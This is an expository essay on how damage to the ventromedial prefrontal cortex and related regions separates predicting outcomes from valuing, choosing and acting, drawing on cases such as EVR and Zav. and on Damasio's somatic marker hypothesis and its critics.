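# Knowing the consequences without being moved to choose: what brain damage shows about evaluation and world models

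## The steps from knowing to acting, and how brain damage separates them

Damage to certain parts of the brain can ruin a person's decisions while leaving intact much of the knowledge that good decisions depend on. Some patients correctly describe what each option will lead to and then pick the worse one. Others deliberate for hours without deciding, or decide and never begin to act. Neuropsychologists have linked the bad choices mainly to damage in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower inner part of the frontal lobes. They have linked many of the failures to start acting with damage in the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select and energise actions.

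A person can know what to do and still fail to do it, even when nothing is at stake. In September 1962 the Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria and two colleagues examined a 43-year-old office worker, whom they call Zav., with a large tumour pressing on the front of both frontal lobes. They asked her to shake hands three times, and she shook many times. When they asked what she was supposed to do, she answered correctly, but on her next try she again shook many times in a row. Counting aloud did not help. She either said "one-two" and made no movement, or said it and could not stop shaking (Luria, Pribram and Homskaya, 1964, *An Experimental Analysis of the Behavioral Disturbance Produced by a Left Frontal Arachnoidal Endothelioma*).

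Neither weakness nor incomprehension explains this. Zav. raised her hand, closed her eyes and pointed to her nose when asked, and she could copy a tapped rhythm that she could not produce from a verbal instruction. But she also echoed questions and got stuck on earlier answers, and Luria and colleagues treat her restatement of the command as partly an echo. Her correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it first appears.

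In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) named the general phenomenon goal neglect, in which a person understands and remembers what a task requires but disregards it. They found it extremely common after frontal damage, but also present in some healthy people, chiefly when a task was new, made several demands at once and gave little feedback about errors. On this evidence, frontal damage increases the frequency and severity of a lapse that can also occur in an intact brain.

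Psychologists often also cite the card-sorting patients of Brenda Milner, who tested people in Montreal before and after brain surgery. In her task, the patient sorts cards by colour, shape or number and hears only "correct" or "incorrect". After ten correct cards in a row, the examiner changes the rule without warning. Kolb (2022), in *Brenda Milner*, reports that patients who lost tissue from the upper outer part of the frontal lobes completed an average of 3.3 of six possible categories before the operation and 1.4 after it. They kept sorting by the old rule. We can't tell from the scores whether they knew the new rule, since a patient who never worked it out would do just as badly.

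Milner's maze is better evidence on this point because the patients heard the rules beforehand. They had to go back one step after an error and never move diagonally. Patients with frontal removals and patients with right temporal removals made similar numbers of errors, about 245 and 260, compared with 92 for healthy people, but the frontal patients broke the rules far more often than anyone else.

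### Four steps

Ordinary decisions have consequences, so making them takes more than following an instruction does. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Decision Making* (Fellows, 2004), a review by a neurologist, divides the process into three stages taken from classical decision theory: identifying the options, assessing their value, and choosing. Four steps work better, because the three stages are too coarse to describe patients who can announce a choice and still not move, and leave little room for the forecasting that has to come before any assessment.

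A person must first *predict* what each option will lead to. Whatever a mind (or an artificial network) uses for this is its world model. The person must then *value* the predicted outcomes on a common scale and *compare* the options by those values. Finally, the person must *activate* behaviour, so that the valued goal starts the action and keeps it going.

Suppose someone is choosing between a cheap flat two hours from work and a more expensive one nearby. If prediction fails, she signs for the cheap flat without being able to describe the commute, and it surprises her. If valuation fails, she can describe the commute exactly, down to the missed evenings, but it doesn't put her off and she takes the cheap flat. If comparison fails, she would seem inconsistent, because she has a sensible opinion of each flat on its own but prefers one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, or goes back and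 forth for weeks. If activation fails, she knows which flat she wants but doesn't call about it, though she may well sign the lease if somebody puts it in front of her.

Several of these problems look alike if an examiner only watches what a person does. Someone who signs one bad lease may have trouble at any of the first three steps, and someone who leaves a lease unsigned may have trouble at comparison or activation. To tell the problems apart, the examiner has to ask what the consequences would be and how good or bad they would be, offer the same choice repeatedly, and see whether prompting helps.

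The steps also overlap. Fellows calls the borders between her own stages somewhat arbitrary, and her discussion of value explains why. A banana is worth a lot to a hungry person and very little to one who has just eaten a pound of them, and its value also depends on what else is on offer. If an option's value depends on the alternatives, then valuing it already involves some comparison.

The distinction between valuation and activation is better supported, at least in animals. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger important for reward and movement, stop working for food but still seem to react normally to pleasant and unpleasant tastes. An animal can evidently like something without working to get it. The evidence Fellows cites for a split between preference and choice in people is more anecdotal. Some patients with frontal damage reportedly say "No!" as they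 keep making a choice that loses them points.

### The regions and their connections

The vmPFC has no sharp boundary. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, explain that lesion researchers generally use the term for the lower half of the inner wall of the prefrontal cortex and the inner part of the orbital surface, which lies above the eye sockets. The term therefore usually includes the medial part of the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). Researchers who scan healthy brains often use it only for the inner wall, so two papers about "the vmPFC" may be about different tissue.

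The connections of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex make it a plausible place for valuation. According to *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function* (Fellows, 2007), its orbital part receives taste, smell and visual information. It exchanges signals with the amygdala, which plays a large part in emotional learning, and with the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger and other bodily states. It also projects to the nucleus accumbens, the part of the basal ganglia most closely tied to reward. Fellows compares the region to an accountant whose estimates of each option's current value guide the regions that organise complex behaviour.

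The lateral OFC lies further out on the same orbital surface, and researchers often group it with the neighbouring cortex on the side of the frontal lobe. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, higher on the outer side, receives more restricted sensory input. It supports selective attention and working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. All these prefrontal areas connect heavily with one another.

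The anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner wall above the vmPFC, seems to matter for turning reward into action. Fellows reports that monkeys with damage there could still learn which objects brought a reward but had trouble learning which movements did. Rats with such damage settled for a small reward that took little effort, although they had worked for a larger one before the damage. She tentatively suggests that the erratic choices typical of ventral frontal damage come from trouble assigning value to things, and that abulia, a severe loss of self-initiated action, occurs because reward fails to drive responses.

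The basal ganglia, which include the caudate and the globus pallidus, form circuits with the frontal cortex. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber described an early version of this anatomy in his lecture *Unity and Diversity of Frontal Lobe Functions* (Teuber, 1972), drawing on Rosvold's experiments with monkeys. One circuit joined the dorsolateral cortex to the head of the caudate and the outer globus pallidus, and damage at any of these points impaired performance on a task that required alternating responses after a delay. Another joined the orbital cortex to a lower part of the caudate and the inner globus pallidus, and damage there impaired performance on a task in which the rewarded object changed. A lesion deep in the brain can therefore have effects similar to those of a lesion in the cortex. Teuber wondered whether the linked structures did the same job or whether experimenters had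 tried too few tasks to find the difference.

### How lesion studies work

A lesion is an area of damaged tissue, and lesion studies examine which abilities people lose when they have one. The informative result is usually a *dissociation*, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. Milner's patients, for example, kept a normal IQ but failed at card sorting. A dissociation alone is weak evidence for two separate processes, because the failed task may only be the harder one, in which case any injury might impair it first.

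A *double dissociation* deals with that objection by adding other patients who show the reverse pattern. In a clear example reported by Kolb, Milner asked patients to write as many words as they could beginning with a given letter, and also tested their memory for verbal material. The mean IQ of both groups below was 115.3.

| Site of removal | Word fluency | Verbal recall |
|---|---|---|
| Left frontal lobe | 35.4 | 18.9 |
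| Left temporal lobe | 57.6 | 12.4 |

The temporal patients had poor memory but did not struggle with fluency, so fluency was not merely the harder task. Teuber, who coined the term "double dissociation", applied it in his lecture on the frontal lobes to a finding by Milner and her student Corsi about memory for order. Patients with right frontal removals had trouble judging which of two abstract pictures they had seen more recently, but could judge words; patients with left frontal removals showed the reverse. Philosophers and neuropsychologists disagree about whether even this pattern proves that the brain contains separate modules.

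"Spared" also means only that the tests tried so far have found no deficit. Milner learned this from the patient K.M. In 1938 a surgeon removed roughly the front third of both his frontal lobes to stop his seizures, and his behaviour and IQ scores improved. Milner recalls in her autobiographical account that when she examined him in 1962, he still had an average IQ and behaved appropriately. But on the card-sorting test he kept following old rules to an unusual degree, a problem that intelligence tests had not detected for more than twenty years.

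With a single case, such as K.M. or EVR, whose decisions after tumour surgery prompted much of the modern work on the vmPFC, an examiner can follow one person through many tests and into daily life, but cannot tell how typical that person is. Group studies help, but vmPFC groups are small. The samples that Schneider and Koenigs illustrate have between five and ten patients each, whose lesions overlap only partly. Teuber also saw that among people with penetrating head wounds, some became impulsive, others became apathetic, and many changed only subtly. Even seemingly identical damage could have quite different effects.

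In a far larger study, published in 2012, Gläscher and colleagues divided the brain scans of 344 patients into tiny cubes and tested whether damage in each cube was associated with low scores. Poor results on a gambling task were associated mostly with damage to the vmPFC, and poor results on tests of planning and control with damage to the dorsolateral and anterior cingulate cortex. This is good evidence for a real difference between the regions, especially given the large sample.

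Experimenters who work with animals can choose where to cut. Milner came close to this with people, since her patients had limited surgical removals and the surgeons drew what they had taken out. Most lesions come from disease or accident and follow the path of an artery, a tumour or a blow. Schneider and Koenigs describe how the usual causes of vmPFC damage differ:

| Cause | Typical damage | Complication |
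|---|---|---|
| Meningioma, a tumour of the brain's coverings | Both sides, towards the front | Slow growth gives the brain time to compensate |
| Burst aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery | Further back, more often on one side | Bleeding may spread the damage, and the surgeon's metal clip distorts scans |
| Stroke in the anterior cerebral artery | Usually one side | Few patients with damage on both sides |
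| Head injury | Scattered, often well beyond the vmPFC | Injury to nerve fibres elsewhere in the brain |

Zav.'s autopsy is an extreme example. The tumour was in her left frontal lobe, but swelling had spread through the left hemisphere as far as the occipital lobe at the back of the brain. Displaced tissue was also squeezing the head of the left caudate. Her case alone can't show whether the endless handshaking came from the frontal cortex, the basal ganglia or both. Teuber excluded patients with tumours from his studies for this kind of reason.

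Comparisons between regions have these problems too. Fellows points out that vmPFC damage is often on both sides and commonly follows aneurysms, tumours or head injuries, whereas dorsolateral damage is usually on one side and commonly follows a stroke, often in an older person with diseased arteries. Dorsolateral strokes may also damage the caudate and the fibres around it. A difference between two such groups of patients could be due to any of these factors as well as to the area of cortex being studied.

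A difference of a few centimetres in the location of the damage can matter too. In one study, patients with vmPFC damage reported little regret on learning that the gamble they had turned down would have paid more, but a later study found normal regret after vmPFC damage. Schneider and Koenigs suggest that damage to the neighbouring lateral OFC, rather than to the vmPFC, caused the earlier result. The lesions in the earlier study extended into the lateral OFC, those in the later study did not, and a separate group with lateral OFC damage did show impaired regret.

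## What patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage still know

EVR was a successful professional, happily married and prudent with money, when he developed severe headaches and the quality of his work declined. A large meningioma had grown along the midline above his nasal cavities and was pushing both frontal lobes upward. When he was 35, surgeons removed the tumour and the frontal tissue it had damaged. Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio published his case in 1985, and Damasio retold it in *Descartes' Error* (1994), where he calls the patient Elliot.

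Scans of EVR's brain showed damage to the orbital and medial parts of both frontal lobes, far more on the right than on the left. The white matter in the core of the right lobe was also gone, which stopped a large part of the right frontal cortex from working. The damage therefore reached well beyond the vmPFC, but the outer surface of his left frontal lobe was unharmed, as were his basal ganglia and the areas that control movement and language.

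Back at work, EVR understood his documents and knew how to sort them. But he might stop sorting to read a single paper closely for the rest of the day, or spend a whole afternoon considering whether to file by date, size or relevance to the case. Damasio remarks that EVR carried out such steps almost too well, at the expense of the larger task. Colleagues and superiors advised and warned him, to no effect, and he lost that job and then others.

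He went into business for himself, in fields ranging from house building to investment management. Friends warned him about one disreputable partner, but he went ahead anyway, put in all his savings and went bankrupt. His marriage ended in divorce, as did a brief second marriage that his family and friends had opposed. He collected junk, and according to Schneider and Koenigs he eventually had to move in with his parents.

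The afternoon EVR spent on the filing system looks like a failure of valuation or comparison. He could describe what each system would be like, but apparently none seemed good enough to settle on, and losing the afternoon didn't seem to matter much to him either. His other problems are harder to assign to a single step. He needed prompting to get started in the morning, which resembles a mild failure of activation, and his habit of drifting from one task to another could come from trouble keeping any goal in mind.

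### A superior IQ and a perfect card sort

Standard tests found nothing wrong with him. Clinicians at another institution had seen no sign of brain disease and attributed his difficulties to problems with emotional adjustment, but psychotherapy didn't help. Because he tested as highly intelligent, people suspected he was faking. The authorities refused him disability payments until Damasio explained that brain damage was causing his failures.

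EVR scored in the average or superior range on every part of the intelligence scale. He also did well on the frontal-lobe tests, which Damasio had expected to detect what the IQ tests missed. He was 100 and 95 per cent accurate on two memory tests that make people count backwards or do sums before they answer, which most patients with frontal damage fail. He completed all six categories of the card-sorting test in 70 cards, while Milner's frontal patients had typically completed far fewer categories. He made sensible estimates when asked questions like how many giraffes there are in New York City, and his personality test results were normal.

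These results exclude several simple explanations. EVR noticed when the sorting rule changed and adjusted to it, so he could use at least some kinds of feedback. But that test gives plain feedback about coloured shapes, and his worst decisions were about people and money. The next question was whether he still understood those.

Eslinger and Damasio began by asking EVR simple questions. They asked whether he would steal if he needed cash and was almost certain not to be caught, and whether he would buy or sell a company's shares given their price over the past month. He answered much as the people in the laboratory would have.

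### Five tests of social knowledge

Jeffrey Saver, a colleague of Damasio's, then gave EVR five more formal tasks. Saver and Damasio (1991) reported the results in *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient*. In his book, Damasio gives a figure only for the fifth task. He compares EVR with a control group on the first, second and fourth, and offers no comparison for the third.

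*Generating options.* EVR heard four awkward social situations and had to suggest ways of dealing with each. In one, a person breaks a spouse's flowerpot and wants to keep the spouse from getting angry. The examiner counted relevant suggestions before and after prompting with questions such as "What else can he do?" EVR did as well as the control group both before and after prompting, and his suggestions were equally relevant.

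The second task tested whether EVR would think of consequences without being asked to. In one of four stories, a bank teller hands a customer too much money, and EVR had to say how the story would go on, including what the customer thinks before and after acting. His score measured how often his answers took consequences into account, and it was higher than the controls'. This shows that consequences came readily to his mind, but it is weaker evidence that his forecasts were accurate.

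The third task tested whether EVR could find means to social ends. He got the beginning and the happy ending of ten stories and had to fill in the middle. In one story, somebody moves to a new neighbourhood and ends up with many good friends. The score is the number of effective steps towards the goal, and Damasio calls EVR's performance impeccable. Each story included the goal, so EVR never had to decide which goals were worth pursuing.

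*Predicting how a scene continues.* EVR saw 30 cartoons of people in various situations and, for each, chose which of three further panels showed the most likely outcome. He did no worse than the controls. This is the most direct test of a world model among the five tasks, because each item has a right answer about what will happen next.

*Moral reasoning.* In the last task, EVR had to resolve moral dilemmas and defend his answers. In one, a man can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. The test, based on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, ranks a person's reasons on five stages, from fear of punishment at stage 1 to social contracts and individual rights at stage 5. EVR scored 4/5, which means between stages 4 and 5. Damasio cites research in which 89 per cent of middle-class American men had reached stage 3 or 4 by the age of 36, and only 11 per cent had reached stage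 5.

EVR himself noticed his difficulty in choosing. At the end of one session, after he had produced plenty of workable options, he smiled and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" Most of the tasks hadn't required him to know, because he could list options, tell stories and pick likely outcomes without committing himself to anything. Only the moral interview required him to decide what someone should do, and there he was deciding for a fictional husband.

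Damasio concluded that EVR's reasoning went wrong late, at or just before the point of choice. He also noticed a change in EVR's emotions that the tests had not measured. EVR described the collapse of his life calmly, and after looking at pictures of burning houses and gory accidents, he said that topics that had once stirred strong feelings no longer did. Damasio summed this up as "to know but not to feel". He suspected that without feeling, EVR could not assign different values to his options, so they all looked about equally good. But he left open the possibility that EVR's thoughts shifted too quickly for him to hold the options in mind long enough to choose, which would be a subtle fault of working memory rather than of valuation.

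### The distance between the tests and EVR's life

Apart from the cartoons, the tests were verbal. Real situations also involve faces, tones of voice and interruptions, and other people react to what one does. If EVR had tried one of his ideas for calming an angry spouse, he would have needed new ideas to respond to the spouse's answer. Damasio acknowledges these gaps. He adds that the tasks compress into minutes what might take days, and that a person who has to keep options in mind for longer may do worse.

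The examiner also did part of EVR's work for him by presenting the problem in all five tasks, though only the cartoon task supplied ready-made answers. A question about what happens after a teller hands over too much money tells the listener that there is something to think about, but nobody pointed out to EVR during the afternoon at the filing desk that time was passing.

It is also unclear whether EVR knew the likely consequences of his bad choices when he made them. He showed his knowledge in stories about other people, but made the bad choices in his own life. The published accounts don't mention anyone asking him before the bankruptcy how likely the venture was to fail. Friends had warned him, but he may not have believed them. A prudent man who had become a poor judge of business partners would also have lost his savings, because he would have predicted the outcome wrongly. The tests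 make this explanation less likely but do not exclude it.

Other patients broadly resemble EVR. MGS, a 50-year-old man with damage to the right ventromedial frontal lobe, kept his general intelligence, abstract thinking and problem solving, but his social judgement and sense of responsibility collapsed. A New York stockbroker whom the neurologist Richard Brickner described in 1932 as "patient A" could still calculate and play a good game of draughts after surgeons removed a large part of both frontal lobes, but he stayed at home planning his return to work and never took the first step. Damasio reports that by 1994 his group had studied twelve patients with damage like EVR's, and that all twelve made poor decisions and had flat emotions, while their basic attention, memory, intelligence and language seemed intact.

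None of this repeats the detailed testing of social knowledge, so the evidence on that still comes mainly from EVR. Such patients may also know less about themselves than about fictional strangers. Schneider and Koenigs list lack of insight among the changes that reliably follow ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain. A patient could explain well what a reckless investor should expect without noticing that he is one himself.

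### Knowledge that does seem to suffer

Mah, Arnold and Grafman (2005), in *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, objected that claims of intact social knowledge rested on single cases or very small samples. They tested 20 patients with ventromedial damage, nine with damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex, mostly dorsolateral, and 23 healthy volunteers. Penetrating head wounds from the Vietnam War accounted for 26 of the 29 patients. The test had four parts:

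| Part | What the person has to do | Ventromedial patients against healthy volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | Pick the drawing that shows the same feeling as a set of faces, gestures and postures | Worse |
| Missing Cartoons | Pick the panel that completes a story about people | Worse |
| Social Translations | Pick the situation in which a phrase such as "please" would mean the same thing | No significant difference |
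| Cartoon Predictions | Pick what happens next, given how a character reacts | No significant difference |

EVR had passed Cartoon Predictions. He never took either of the two parts on which the group did badly, so his results don't conflict with theirs, and he may have had the same difficulty without anyone finding it. MGS, too, had become less sensitive to social nuances.

The deficit was sizeable. Out of 37 points, healthy volunteers averaged 24.6, patients with ventromedial damage on one side 20.6, and patients with damage on both sides 17.8. Guessing would earn about 11. The ventromedial patients seem to have had trouble with feelings in particular. Mah and colleagues compared these scores with those on an intelligence subtest in which people arrange pictures into a story. The two scores correlated strongly among the dorsolateral patients (0.81) but only weakly among the ventromedial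 patients (0.21). Across all the patients, those who read expressions and scenes worse tended to behave more abnormally during testing.

It is less certain that the deficit is specific to vmPFC damage. The dorsolateral patients did not differ significantly from the healthy volunteers, but there were only nine of them. Mah and colleagues reply that ventromedial subgroups of ten patients still did poorly. However, in the subgroup with damage on one side of the brain, a four-point shortfall was not statistically significant, so a similar shortfall among nine dorsolateral patients could have gone undetected. The "ventromedial" group was also defined broadly, as anyone with damage in any of several areas, including Brodmann area 47, which lies towards the outer side of the orbital surface.

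If the finding holds, some of these patients' bad decisions begin before valuation. A man who doesn't see that his wife is annoyed will mispredict what she does next, and so misjudge his options even if his values are normal. Patients can lack this kind of evidence about other people and still fully know the social rules. EVR, for example, could have explained why it is wrong to keep the teller's money and still have missed the teller's expression.

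Single cases can differ widely. Cicerone and Tanenbaum described a woman with an orbitofrontal head injury in 1997. According to Mah and colleagues, she took three of the four parts of the test and did poorly on all of them, including the one EVR had passed. Someone who saw only her results would have concluded that the region is necessary for predicting how social situations turn out.

Later work also raises doubts about whether vmPFC patients can still think of options, which was EVR's first task. Schneider and Koenigs describe a 2017 study by Peters and colleagues in which vmPFC patients had to suggest solutions to open-ended problems, some social (an angry friend at a party) and some not (having no money to pay a restaurant bill). The patients came up with fewer valid options than the comparison groups did. In earlier studies, vmPFC patients also had difficulty making a workable plan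 for saving money, and they found fewer suitable apartments in a mock search even though they spent longer on it.

EVR's fluency may therefore have been above average for patients with this damage, as his intelligence was. His case is striking because low intelligence can't explain his failures, but his superior intelligence also makes his case weak evidence of what a typical patient still knows.

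### Damage before the facts are learned

EVR had a working vmPFC for 35 years before he lost much of it, long enough to learn how people behave and what they expect of one another. A child with similar damage might never learn these things. In 1999 Damasio's group at the University of Iowa described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before the age of 16 months.

The first patient was a woman of 20. A car had run over her when she was 15 months old, but she seemed to recover within days. When she was three, her parents noticed that neither verbal nor physical punishment had much effect on her. As a teenager she stole, lied constantly and attacked people, and she went through several treatment facilities, although her teachers thought her capable. The second patient, a man of 23, had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe at three months. His difficulties were milder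 until he left school, after which he ran up large debts, stole clumsily and threatened people. Both came from stable homes with well-adjusted siblings, and both scored normally on basic tests of intelligence, memory and language.

So far this resembles a harsher version of EVR's history. Of the more than 25 patients the same group had seen whose damage occurred in adulthood, few stole or were violent, and when they harmed anyone, it was usually themselves. The greater difference appeared when the two young adults took four of the tests EVR had taken, all but the cartoons. They thought of few ways to resolve conflicts between people, gave little thought to the social and emotional effects of decisions, and failed to identify the main issue in a dilemma. Their moral reasoning was mostly about avoiding punishment, a level typical of ten-year-olds, whereas EVR had scored near the top of the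 scale. They also chose badly in a card game with real patterns of gain and loss, as patients injured in adulthood do.

The comparison strengthens EVR's results in one respect. Two people of normal intelligence failed the tests he passed, so the tests were not so easy that anyone of normal intelligence would pass them.

It also suggests that valuation helps people acquire social knowledge. A child who loses friends by lying is hurt by the loss, and so has a reason to notice and remember what caused it. A child who barely registers punishment and disapproval learns much less from the same events. The Iowa group similarly proposed that the damage may have disrupted the cortex's control over the brain's systems for reward and punishment, so that the children never built up the knowledge that depends on those systems. EVR could lose his valuation and keep the facts because he had already learned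 them. If so, knowledge is independent of valuation in adults partly because they acquired it while their valuation was intact.

Older cases support the same conclusion, though the damage is less precisely located. Damasio cites a patient, described by Ackerly and Benton in 1948, who had frontal damage from around birth and never behaved normally. In 1940, Hebb and Penfield described a boy who had developed normally until a skull fracture at 16 destroyed frontal cortex on both sides. After that, his social development stopped and his behaviour got worse.

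The two Iowa patients' problems may have other explanations. Only the woman had ventromedial damage on both sides. The man's damage was confined to the right side, but it extended to the outer surface of the frontal lobe and into the anterior cingulate. Both also failed to improve normally at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves discs between pegs, and the woman did badly at card sorting, which EVR had found easy. Their trouble with learning may therefore have extended to nonsocial tasks. Social isolation could also have worsened the woman's difficulties, because a girl without friends who moves between institutions has fewer chances to learn how friendships work.

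The low moral scores are ambiguous as well. The interview is scored on the reasons a person gives, so someone with a low score may know the conventional reasons but not offer them. Indifference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since EVR felt very little and still offered them. Asking such patients what most people would consider wrong, and separately what they themselves would do, would help to distinguish what they never learned from what they never cared about.

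## How somatic markers are supposed to turn knowledge into choice

Damasio suspected that EVR could not value his options without feeling, and he developed this idea into the somatic marker hypothesis, probably the best-known explanation of why people with vmPFC damage choose badly. A somatic marker is a signal about the state of the body, such as a knot in the stomach, that a person has learned to associate with a certain kind of outcome. When the person considers an option that could lead to a similar outcome, the signal returns and makes the option more or less attractive.

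### From a bad experience to a marker

Suppose a man lends money to a charming acquaintance who then disappears with it. He remembers what the acquaintance promised, what he agreed to and how it ended. When he found out, his heart pounded and he felt sick to his stomach. Damasio (1996), in *The Somatic Marker Hypothesis and the Possible Functions of the Prefrontal Cortex*, proposes that the brain handles the facts and the bodily reaction differently. Many areas of the cortex hold the facts. The brain doesn't need a permanent record of the reaction because it can produce it again on demand. It does need to store the link between this kind of situation and this kind of bodily state, and Damasio places that link in the vmPFC.

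Rather like an index entry, the link contains neither the facts nor the feeling, but it lets one bring back the other. The region's connections suit it to this role, and Damasio notes that it was the only frontal region known to send signals to the centres that control the internal organs.

Years later, another charming man offers him a business partnership. He recalls what happened last time and imagines how this partnership might end. At almost the same moment, the link in the vmPFC activates the amygdala and other structures that act on the body, and his stomach tightens. The somatosensory cortices, which register the state of the body, detect the change. In Damasio's account, these cortices include the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. He now has both the imagined ending and an unpleasant bodily state in mind, so the ending seems bad to him.

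This may lead him to reject the partnership at once, or to keep thinking about how it could fail, because markers also strengthen attention and working memory. Damasio supposes that markers help reasoning rather than replace it, by ruling out some options and favouring others until few enough remain for the person to weigh the costs and benefits. The woman looking for a flat would picture the missed evenings, feel her spirits sink and cross the distant flat off her list before she had compared the rents. Her marker would account for most of her evaluation, and it would make the comparison easier by shortening the list.

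### Two loops, with or without awareness

The man's stomach actually tightened, an example of what Damasio calls the "body loop", in which the brain changes the body and then senses the change. In the "as-if body loop", the vmPFC signals the somatosensory cortices without first changing the body, and they adopt the activity pattern they would have shown if the stomach had tightened. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, a critical review, compare this to movement control, in which the brain predicts how a movement will feel before the limb moves. Damasio believes that the body loop came first, both in evolution and in each person's development, but that people may now use it less often than the as-if loop.

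Either loop can operate with or without awareness. If the man notices the tightening, it acts as an alarm, which most people would call a gut feeling. If he doesn't notice it, it can still bias him against the partnership, perhaps by changing the release of dopamine, and he may believe he turned the offer down on the figures alone. Damasio thinks many everyday decisions happen this way. Experimenters therefore need a physiological measurement to test the account, because a person who reports feeling nothing may still have had a marker.

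### More than the claim that emotion matters

Many theories give emotion a role in decisions. Dunn and colleagues describe a 1992 theory called "affect as information", in which people consult their current mood when they judge an option, so someone who happens to be cheerful is more willing to see an unfamiliar film. Another, decision affect theory, holds that people are disappointed when a different choice would have turned out better, which makes them less likely to repeat their choice. Neither theory requires a signal from the body or a contribution from the vmPFC.

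Damasio makes the much stronger claim that the signal must arise before the choice, belong to one particular predicted outcome, represent a state of the body and depend on the vmPFC. The finding that people with flat emotions make poor decisions fits his account, but also fits nearly every rival that gives emotion a role. Evidence about when the signal occurs, or what part the body plays in it, is more useful for telling the theories apart.

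The central idea is older than Damasio's work. Dunn and colleagues point out that Nauta proposed in 1971 that people choose between alternatives by comparing the emotional response each one evokes, and that frontal damage prevents them from combining signals from inside the body with information about the world. He used the term "navigational markers". Damasio added a more detailed brain circuit, a fuller description of the as-if loop and experiments that could test the idea.

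### What should fail without the vmPFC

If the vmPFC stores the links, a person who loses it should still remember the facts but no longer have the bodily reactions that used to come with them. Simple reactions should survive, because signals from a loud noise can reach the amygdala from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, without passing through the cortex. Damasio therefore predicted that patients would startle normally at a bang but respond weakly to anything whose emotional force depends on understanding it.

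Damasio also predicted that without markers, the options would become almost equal in value, and the person would have to reason through each one and its possible outcomes. This is slow and easily goes wrong. But he describes random and impulsive choosing as a related pattern. That weakens the prediction considerably, because the same loss is supposed to explain both hours of deliberation and snap decisions, and he gives no rule for which to expect.

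A more specific prediction is that the damage should do great harm in situations with an emotional history but little in others. EVR's disastrous business partnership fits this well. His afternoon at the filing desk is harder to explain, because few people have strong feelings about sorting papers by date or size. Damasio could reply that EVR lacked the unease most people feel as they waste an afternoon at work. That is plausible, but one could explain almost any bad decision this way after the fact.

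### Skin conductance and disturbing pictures

Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990), in *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically*, reported the first physiological test. They measured skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes a person sweat slightly. According to Damasio's 1996 description of this line of experiments, the participants were healthy people, patients with damage outside the frontal lobes and patients with vmPFC damage on both sides. They looked at neutral pictures, such as landscapes and abstract patterns, and at pictures of mutilated bodies or social catastrophes.

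Healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere responded to the disturbing pictures and hardly at all to the neutral ones. The vmPFC patients did not respond even to the disturbing pictures. All three groups responded normally to a loud noise or a deep breath, so the vmPFC patients' sweat glands and the nerves that control them were working. According to Schneider and Koenigs, later group studies also found reduced physiological arousal to emotional stimuli after vmPFC damage.

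A 1999 conditioning experiment supports the distinction between simple and complex stimuli. Bechara and colleagues in Damasio's group repeatedly showed people a visual signal just before a loud noise. Dunn and colleagues report that vmPFC patients learned to respond to the signal as healthy people did, while patients with amygdala damage did not. The vmPFC is evidently not necessary for every learned bodily reaction, but it may matter mainly for reactions to complex scenes or to remembered or imagined events.

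Dunn and colleagues, citing a 1991 paper by Damasio's group, mention that patients' emotional responses to the pictures can improve when someone directs them to look carefully. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the damage destroyed the link between seeing a mutilated body and feeling disturbed, because looking more closely could not restore a destroyed link. Some of the links may have survived, or other regions may be able to trigger the reaction. Dunn and colleagues suggest apathy as another possibility. An apathetic patient may not make the effort to study a picture or to avoid a loss.

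Damasio has a reasonable answer to this. Markers are supposed to strengthen attention, so a person without them might look at a picture and take in little of it until somebody tells him to pay attention. In daily life, people usually look at things without such instructions.

Even if the weak response is real, the study doesn't show that it causes bad decisions, because every vmPFC patient in it had a history of poor decisions as well as the damage. A better test would include people with the same damage but sound judgement, to see whether they still respond to the pictures. Skin conductance also doesn't distinguish well between pleasant and unpleasant arousal, and a somatic marker is supposed to mark an outcome as good or bad.

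Naccache and colleagues reported in 2005 that a later patient, RMB, who had damage to the inner part of the left frontal lobe, did badly on a gambling task but had normal feelings and physiological responses when looking at emotional pictures. Dunn and colleagues count this against Damasio's hypothesis. This evidence isn't decisive, because RMB might have reacted to pictures but not to the prospect of losing money. Bechara, Tranel and colleagues (1996), in *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes*, came closer to measuring a somatic marker by recording skin conductance just before people chose a card.

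### Rolls's direct route

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls accepts that the orbitofrontal cortex represents how rewarding something is, but he thinks the brain can use this information without involving the body. His *Emotion and Decision Making Explained* (2015) describes several routes from value to action. One goes through the language system and lets people make explicit plans with several steps. Another includes the anterior cingulate cortex, which learns which actions produce which outcomes, and the striatum (the part of the basal ganglia that includes the caudate and nucleus accumbens), which supports habits. Bodily responses are a separate output. On this view, a person's palms sweat because the brain has judged an option dangerous, and the sweating need not contribute to the decision.

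In Damasio's body loop, the brain has to convert its estimate of an outcome into changes in the heart, gut and muscles, wait for these organs to respond, and then infer the estimate from their condition. Rolls (2025) still objects in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that such a detour would be inefficient and noisy. A person's heart also speeds up after climbing stairs or drinking coffee, and the brain would have to separate these effects from the marker.

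Beyond the objections about speed and noise, Dunn and colleagues argue that something in the brain must already have recognised the option as bad in order to set off the bodily response, and that it could simply pass that information to the regions that control action. In Damasio's account, the stored link in the vmPFC does the recognising, so it is hard to see what sending the signal through the body adds.

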